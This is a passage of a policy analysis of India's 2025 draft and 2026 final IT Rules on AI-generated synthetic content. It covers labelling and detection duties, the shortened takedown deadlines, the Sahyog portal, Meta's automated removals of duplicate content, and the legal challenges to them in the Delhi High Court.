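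Whether Banerjee was right about the duty depends on how one reads an explanation that MeitY attached to the rule. It makes a platform responsible for taking "reasonable and proportionate technical measures" to check what users declare "and to ensure" that no synthetic content goes up without a declaration or label. The grammar allows two readings. If "reasonable and proportionate" also limits the duty "to ensure", a platform only has to make a sensible attempt to keep such content off, but otherwise it has to guarantee that none goes up.

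The December 2023 advisory raised the same difficulty, and Nikhil Pahwa's objection that detection always misses something applies equally to the stricter reading of the draft. MeitY could have made the meaning clear by repeating the word "reasonable" in the second half of the sentence.

The checks might also create evidence against the platform. A detector usually gives a score, and the company chooses the score at which it acts. Suppose the threshold is 60 per cent and a video scores 40, so it goes up without a label, but it later turns out to be fake. A prosecutor could argue that the platform had a warning on file and "knowingly" failed to act. A company that had never scanned the video would have no such record, although it would have broken the duty to scan.

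The word "knowingly" is a fair defence, because a platform that gets a low score and believes that score does not know the video is fake. *Shreya Singhal* supports this defence less than it seems to, because the Supreme Court was interpreting "actual knowledge" in Section 79, whereas the draft used "knowingly" in a separate test of due diligence. Still, a score of 40 per cent falls far short of knowledge, and the risk to a careful platform looks small. But a cautious company can reduce that risk further by lowering its threshold for labelling, which harms people whose real posts are then labelled as synthetic. Banerjee warned that platforms might start to label content "merely on suspicion".

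### When only some fakes carry a label

In remarks carried by LexisNexis, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, defended labels as giving people a chance to examine content, knowing "that it is not masquerading as the truth". This works for labelled posts, but IT for Change cited misinformation research that found that once a platform labels some false posts, people tend to see the unlabelled ones as more accurate. If viewers learn to expect a label on synthetic video, a fake that has lost its label may look more convincing than it would have before.

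The research concerned labels on misinformation, while the draft's labels would describe how someone made a picture, not whether it is true, so the effect might be weaker. Still, the people most likely to remove labels are those who mean to deceive, so the worst fakes would tend to be the ones without labels. Banerjee raised the same problem and proposed teaching the public that labels are "indicators, not absolute judgments". That would help, but it would be hard to keep in mind while scrolling through a phone.

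IT for Change thought that labels also failed to address a larger cause of harm, the recommendation systems that spread a fake to millions of people. It wanted large platforms to have "circuit breakers" that slow the spread of harmful synthetic posts, stricter posting limits for repeat offenders, and audits of what their systems promote. A platform could slow the spread of a video it judged harmful without proving that the video was synthetic, and IT for Change wanted trained human moderators who know the local language and context to make that judgement.

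### AI generators and safe harbour

Rule 3(3) applied to any "intermediary" that offers a tool for creating synthetic content. IT for Change feared that companies running image and text generators would use this wording to claim they were intermediaries. They could then add the required labels and seek safe harbour for whatever their systems produced. But a generator's output depends partly on the company's own choices about training data and safeguards, so it is not simply other people's content.

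SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights legal organisation, argued that such companies are not intermediaries because their chatbots generate content, which an intermediary under the IT Act does not do. MeitY cannot widen a definition in an Act of Parliament by amending the rules made under it, so in SFLC.in's view only Parliament could extend the definition to these companies.

This is a good answer to IT for Change, but if SFLC.in is right, Rule 3(3) would not apply to a company that only runs an image generator, and many fakes would start out with no label. The rule might still apply to a social network that has its own AI tools, such as X with its chatbot Grok, but X's safe harbour for what users post would not obviously extend to what Grok writes. IT for Change and WITNESS both concluded that India needed a separate AI law, with duties for the companies that build and run the systems.

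### The call for withdrawal

Apar Gupta, director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, said in a statement quoted by WITNESS that the foundation wanted MeitY to withdraw the draft. The foundation called the draft "well-intentioned but dangerously expansive" and warned of compelled speech, intrusive monitoring and general surveillance, according to CADE's *IFF issues initial statement on India’s draft information technology amendment rules, 2025*. Pahwa had left the foundation years earlier, so its position is not necessarily his or MediaNama's.

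Tattle made the best practical argument for withdrawing the draft. Its submission held that existing law already covered the main harms and that the problem was enforcement. Police stations had no clear procedures for handling digital evidence, forensic laboratories were slow, and investigators struggled to prove in court that nobody had tampered with a file. Labels would not fix these problems. They also do little for a woman whose face someone has put into a sexual video, since the video humiliates her even if every viewer knows it is fake. She needs the video removed, and the 24-hour rule already entitled her to that.

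Withdrawal, however, would have left India with no binding duty to mark synthetic content when it is made. Despite its objections, WITNESS wanted such a duty, and its narrower definition and more flexible label would have fixed much of what was wrong with Rule 3(3). The case for dropping Rule 4(1A) was stronger, because the platforms' checks depended on detectors that did not work well enough. MeitY did not withdraw either rule, and Krishnan said after the consultation that the rules were in the final stages of legal vetting.

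## The rules adopted in February 2026

MeitY notified the final rules on 10 February 2026 and brought them into force on 20 February, giving companies ten days to change their systems (Mondaq, 2026). On 26 February, the ministry corrected two passages that had cited India's new code of criminal procedure but not the new penal code (MeitY, 2026).

The final rules keep the structure of the October draft but narrow the definition of synthetic content and make the labelling requirement more flexible. They also add a list of banned synthetic content and much shorter removal deadlines, neither of which MeitY had put out for comment.

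| Subject | 2025 draft | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Anything made or altered by computer that appears authentic, including text | Realistic audio, images and video of people or events |
| Exemptions | None | Routine edits, good-faith documents, accessibility and translation |
| Label on images and video | At least 10 per cent of the display | "Prominent", with no fixed size |
| Label on audio | In the first 10 per cent of the running time | A notice before the content starts |
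| Metadata | An alternative to the label | Required as well as the label, where technically feasible |
| User declarations | Large platforms ask for them and check them | The same |
| Banned synthetic content | No separate list | Sexual material, false documents, weapons, deceptive depictions of people and events |
| Removal after an official order | Within 36 hours, as before | Within three hours |

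### The narrower definition

Synthetically generated information now means audio, images or video that were made or altered with a computer and appear real. According to MeitY, the content must also show a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to find "indistinguishable" from the real thing. Freshfields points out that the definition excludes AI-generated text, although the older rules on unlawful text still apply. A realistic landscape arguably needs no label either if it shows no person or event.

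SCC Online (2026), a legal news service, lists three exemptions:

- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment or compression, that does not materially change the meaning;
- documents, presentations, and teaching or research materials made in good faith, unless they amount to false records;
- changes made solely for purposes such as accessibility, translation or searchability, if they leave the material parts of the original alone.

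These exemptions meet most of the complaints about harmless edits. Banerjee's news photograph, with adjusted colour and sharpness, no longer needs a label. IGAP had asked for a test of whether an edit changes anything important, and the word "materially" provides one. An editing program can't detect good faith, but the first exemption also covers "routine" edits, so a company can usually judge an edit by what it does, not why the user made it.

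The new definition also partly answers the virtual reality question in the title of Pandey's second MediaNama article. It covers a lifelike copy of a real person but probably not a realistic, empty virtual room. The rules don't require a label to fill a tenth of the headset's display in either case.

### Labels and checks

The adopted rules dropped the 10 per cent label, which industry had opposed. The new audio rule is clearer than the old one, since a podcaster can no longer wait until minutes into an episode to disclose that a voice is synthetic. But the rules now require labels to be "prominent", which is harder to measure than a percentage, so a company can argue that a small label is prominent enough.

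WITNESS had wanted labels and metadata to work together, and the final rules require both. The metadata can include a unique identifier or information about the tool that made the file, so WITNESS's privacy objection to unique identifiers still applies. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of questions and answers on the amendment, adds that a service may not offer a "remove watermark" button or a way to export a file without its metadata.

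Despite objections, MeitY still requires large platforms to ask users whether a post is synthetic, check the answer before publication and label the post if necessary. The narrower definition makes this somewhat easier because platforms no longer have to look for AI-written text, which Banerjee considered very hard to detect. But it does not solve the problem of unreliable audio and video detectors, which WITNESS and Tattle described.

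The rules also keep the draft's ambiguous duty "to ensure" that no unlabelled synthetic content is posted. SCC Online presents this as separate from the duty to take reasonable technical steps. That is the stricter of the two readings and the more open to Nikhil Pahwa's objection about imperfect detection.

Parts of the December 2023 advisory became law at the same time, two years after Chandrasekhar had promised this. Platforms must now remind users of the rules every three months instead of once a year, and warn them about criminal penalties.

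### Banned synthetic content

Services that offer tools for making synthetic content must use technical measures to stop users from producing child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent and other obscene content. They must also stop users from producing false documents, material that helps people obtain explosives or weapons, and false depictions of real people or events that are likely to deceive.

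The final rules answer one of the best objections to the draft, that labels do little for the victim of a faked sexual video. A label doesn't make such a video acceptable, and the tool is supposed to refuse to make it. But the rule still applies only to intermediaries, so it doesn't address SFLC.in's argument that a company running an image generator is not one.

The adopted rules are harder on satirists than the draft, which would have required them only to label a realistic parody. MeitY did not adopt the satire exemption that IGAP wanted, and its examples of banned content include deepfakes of people making statements they never made, which are common in political parody. A satirist can argue that nobody was likely to be deceived, and a prominent label would support that defence. But a cautious company may find it simpler to block any request that names a minister.

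The Internet Freedom Foundation complained that these prohibitions were "absent from the draft", according to NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026). CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, made the same complaint about the new duties in general. Their complaint was reasonable, because MeitY received detailed comments on the size of a label but none on its most restrictive provisions, which nobody outside the government had seen.

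### The new deadlines

The shorter deadlines apply to all content and not only to AI-generated posts, as *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) explains.

| What the platform receives | Earlier limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, a sexual act or impersonation, including morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
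| Another complaint asking for removal of content listed in Rule 3(1)(b), with some exceptions | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

According to MeitY, the three-hour deadline in Rule 3(1)(d) starts when a platform receives a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised officer, who must hold at least the rank of deputy inspector general of police. ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* correctly mentioned only government and court orders. Telecomlive's *Social media firms must remove ‘unlawful, hurtful’ content within three hours* also included a formal grievance from a user, or the platform's own awareness of a clear violation.

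The confusion may come from another new clause, which requires platforms to act quickly whenever they learn of a violation involving synthetic content, including from a complaint. That clause does not specify a number of hours.

A user's complaint can lead to an even shorter deadline of two hours, which applies to impersonation as well as intimate imagery. If Rashmika Mandanna complained about her video today, the platform would have two hours to remove it instead of 24. If a fan reported the same video, the platform would have up to 36 hours.

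Officials defended the change by arguing that 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral (Singh, 2026, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*). One official told ThePrint that the law did not require platforms to do anything "beyond their capability". The Internet Freedom Foundation replied that the deadlines "eliminate any meaningful human review".

The officials' case is strong for intimate images and for a faked video of a riot, where most of the harm happens in the first few hours. It is much weaker for an old post that an official considers defamatory, which the three-hour limit also covers. The platforms' technical ability to detect content is not relevant here, because an official notice already identifies the post. The platform still needs time to work out whether the notice is lawful, and a small web host may have no one available to read a notice that arrives at midnight.

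Human review matters even more under the two-hour limit, because no judge or official has looked at the case first. A politician who dislikes a genuine recording can complain that it is a deepfake. A moderator then has two hours to decide whether the complaint is true, and taking the recording down is the safer choice for the company.

On 6 August, Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, said that platforms "are now required" to meet the three-hour limit, according to IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026). The government also cited its own detection tools, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak. The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) and Singh both wrongly described the limit as a new proposal, although it had been in force for more than five months.

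### Official orders and automatic copies

Most official notices now reach platforms through Sahyog, a website the government launched in 2024. State and central agencies, including the police, use it to report posts they consider unlawful. X calls it a "censorship portal" and has been fighting the government over it in court, according to *What is Modi’s automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026).

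The government can also block content under Section 69A of the IT Act. The Supreme Court upheld that power in *Shreya Singhal* because it was limited to narrow grounds and came with safeguards, including written reasons and a chance for affected speakers to be heard. Sinha (2026), in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*, argues that the government has built a parallel system outside those safeguards. The Internet Freedom Foundation, quoted by Human Rights Watch (2026), says Sahyog has no hearings, no review by an independent committee and no public disclosure.

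Agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, according to government figures that Sinha took from a MediaNama report. State authorities sent 82 per cent of them. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) reports nearly 200,000 removal orders for the same months, compared with 2,300 in the year from October 2024. There might be more addresses than orders because one order can list several addresses.

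Meta reports a far larger number, 5.44 million items restricted in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. It attributes the jump to automated detection of "100% identical copies", not to a rise in legal requests. Google received requests covering more than 65,000 items in the same period, its highest figure so far. It does not report on its use of automated tools.

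The copies matter because Rule 4(4) now requires large platforms to use automated tools to find and remove exact duplicates of officially removed material. Previously, they only had to "endeavour" to find them. The rule requires "appropriate human oversight" and regular reviews of the tools for accuracy and bias, but a company can do those reviews without anyone looking at each post the tools remove. Iyer cites a report that Meta has connected its systems directly to Sahyog, so that they process orders without any employee reviewing them.

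Sinha describes the duty as still limited to copies of material removed under Rule 3(1)(d). This leaves the gap that existed in 2023. A platform must search for copies of a cartoon that a police officer reported, but not for copies of a video it removed because Mandanna complained.

Pahwa told the news agency AFP that the system was "automated censorship" and that users often never learn of removal orders. Evidence since then largely supports him on how little users are told. In cases that the fact-checking site Alt News examined, Meta's messages to users mentioned only a "legal request" or an "automated system". They did not name the authority, give its reasons or offer a way to appeal. WITNESS had asked for notice and a way to appeal in its comments on the draft.

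Journalists have had little more success than users. Surya (2026) reports in *Delimitation bill posts to book cover* that a freedom of information request about Sahyog notices went unanswered, and that only one police station replied to questions sent to the Delhi police.

### The cases in the Delhi High Court

On 25 November 2026, Manu Jain of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, asked the Delhi High Court to strike down Rule 4(4). The petition concerns posts that Meta made unavailable in India between 29 September and 23 November, including a birthday greeting, a wedding invitation and a tribute to the father of Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition. According to the petition, which MediaNama also covered, the posts had only Gandhi's name or photograph in common. *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* (Jha,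 2026) reports the allegation that Meta used his name and photograph as keywords.

A system that matched only exact copies would not confuse a wedding invitation with another post, so if the petition is right, Meta's software is doing more than the rule requires. Meta may have loosened the match to catch compressed copies, a problem Gautham Koorma raised at MediaNama's 2024 discussion. A looser match would also catch innocent posts. The software might also match a single photograph within a post, so one order could affect every later post that used the same portrait. Meta has called the system an "unprecedented" technical effort that it is still refining, and it later restored some of the posts.

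The restrictions also reached people outside the party. Instagram restricted the political cartoonist Satish Acharya's account from September to October, and in late October it took down videos about Supreme Court hearings by the legal news site LiveLaw. This makes deliberate bias against Congress a less likely explanation than a careless system, although the petition does not have to prove bias to succeed against the rule. LiveLaw also challenged Rule 4(4), and on 19 November the court formally asked the other side to respond. MeitY had presented the February amendment as a response to deepfakes, but the affected posts included a wedding invitation and court reporting, which are not deepfakes.

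Meta opposed the Youth Congress petition on 3 December. Its lawyer, Arvind Datar, argued that the challenge to the law was a dispute with the central government (Biswas, 2026, *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC*). That is a fair argument about the validity of Rule 4(4), but it does not explain why Meta restricted posts that the rule does not seem to cover. The court adjourned the case until 18 January 2027.

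### The proposal to make advisories binding

On 30 March 2026, less than six weeks after the new rules took effect, MeitY published another draft. It would make compliance with the ministry's clarifications, advisories and directions part of due diligence, so a platform that ignored one could lose safe harbour. This would settle the old argument over whether advisories are binding in the ministry's favour. In *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026), MeitY set a deadline of 14 April for comments and promised to keep them confidential.

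According to SFLC.in (2026), the same draft would replace the "prominent" label with one that stays visible throughout a video. SFLC.in doubted that any label could be made impossible to remove. MeitY described the changes as "clarificatory and procedural", but the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on free expression and privacy in technology, called them substantive in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026).

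On 10 October, while protesters in Delhi demanded the resignation of the Chief Election Commissioner, MeitY sent Meta an advisory. It asked the company to review its recommendation algorithms so that they did not expose users disproportionately to "a single or limited set of narratives", Iyer reports. The next day, Instagram restricted a video of police trying to detain a woman at the protest that had more than 11 million views. The timing does not prove that the advisory caused the restriction. But under the March proposal, Meta could have risked its safe harbour by refusing to change what it recommended, even though no statute defines how many narratives would satisfy such a request.

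Vengattil and Kalra list no amendment after February's in their description of the law at the end of November. MeitY published the March text as a proposal, and until the ministry notifies a change, the older view that advisories have no legal force of their own is still safer.
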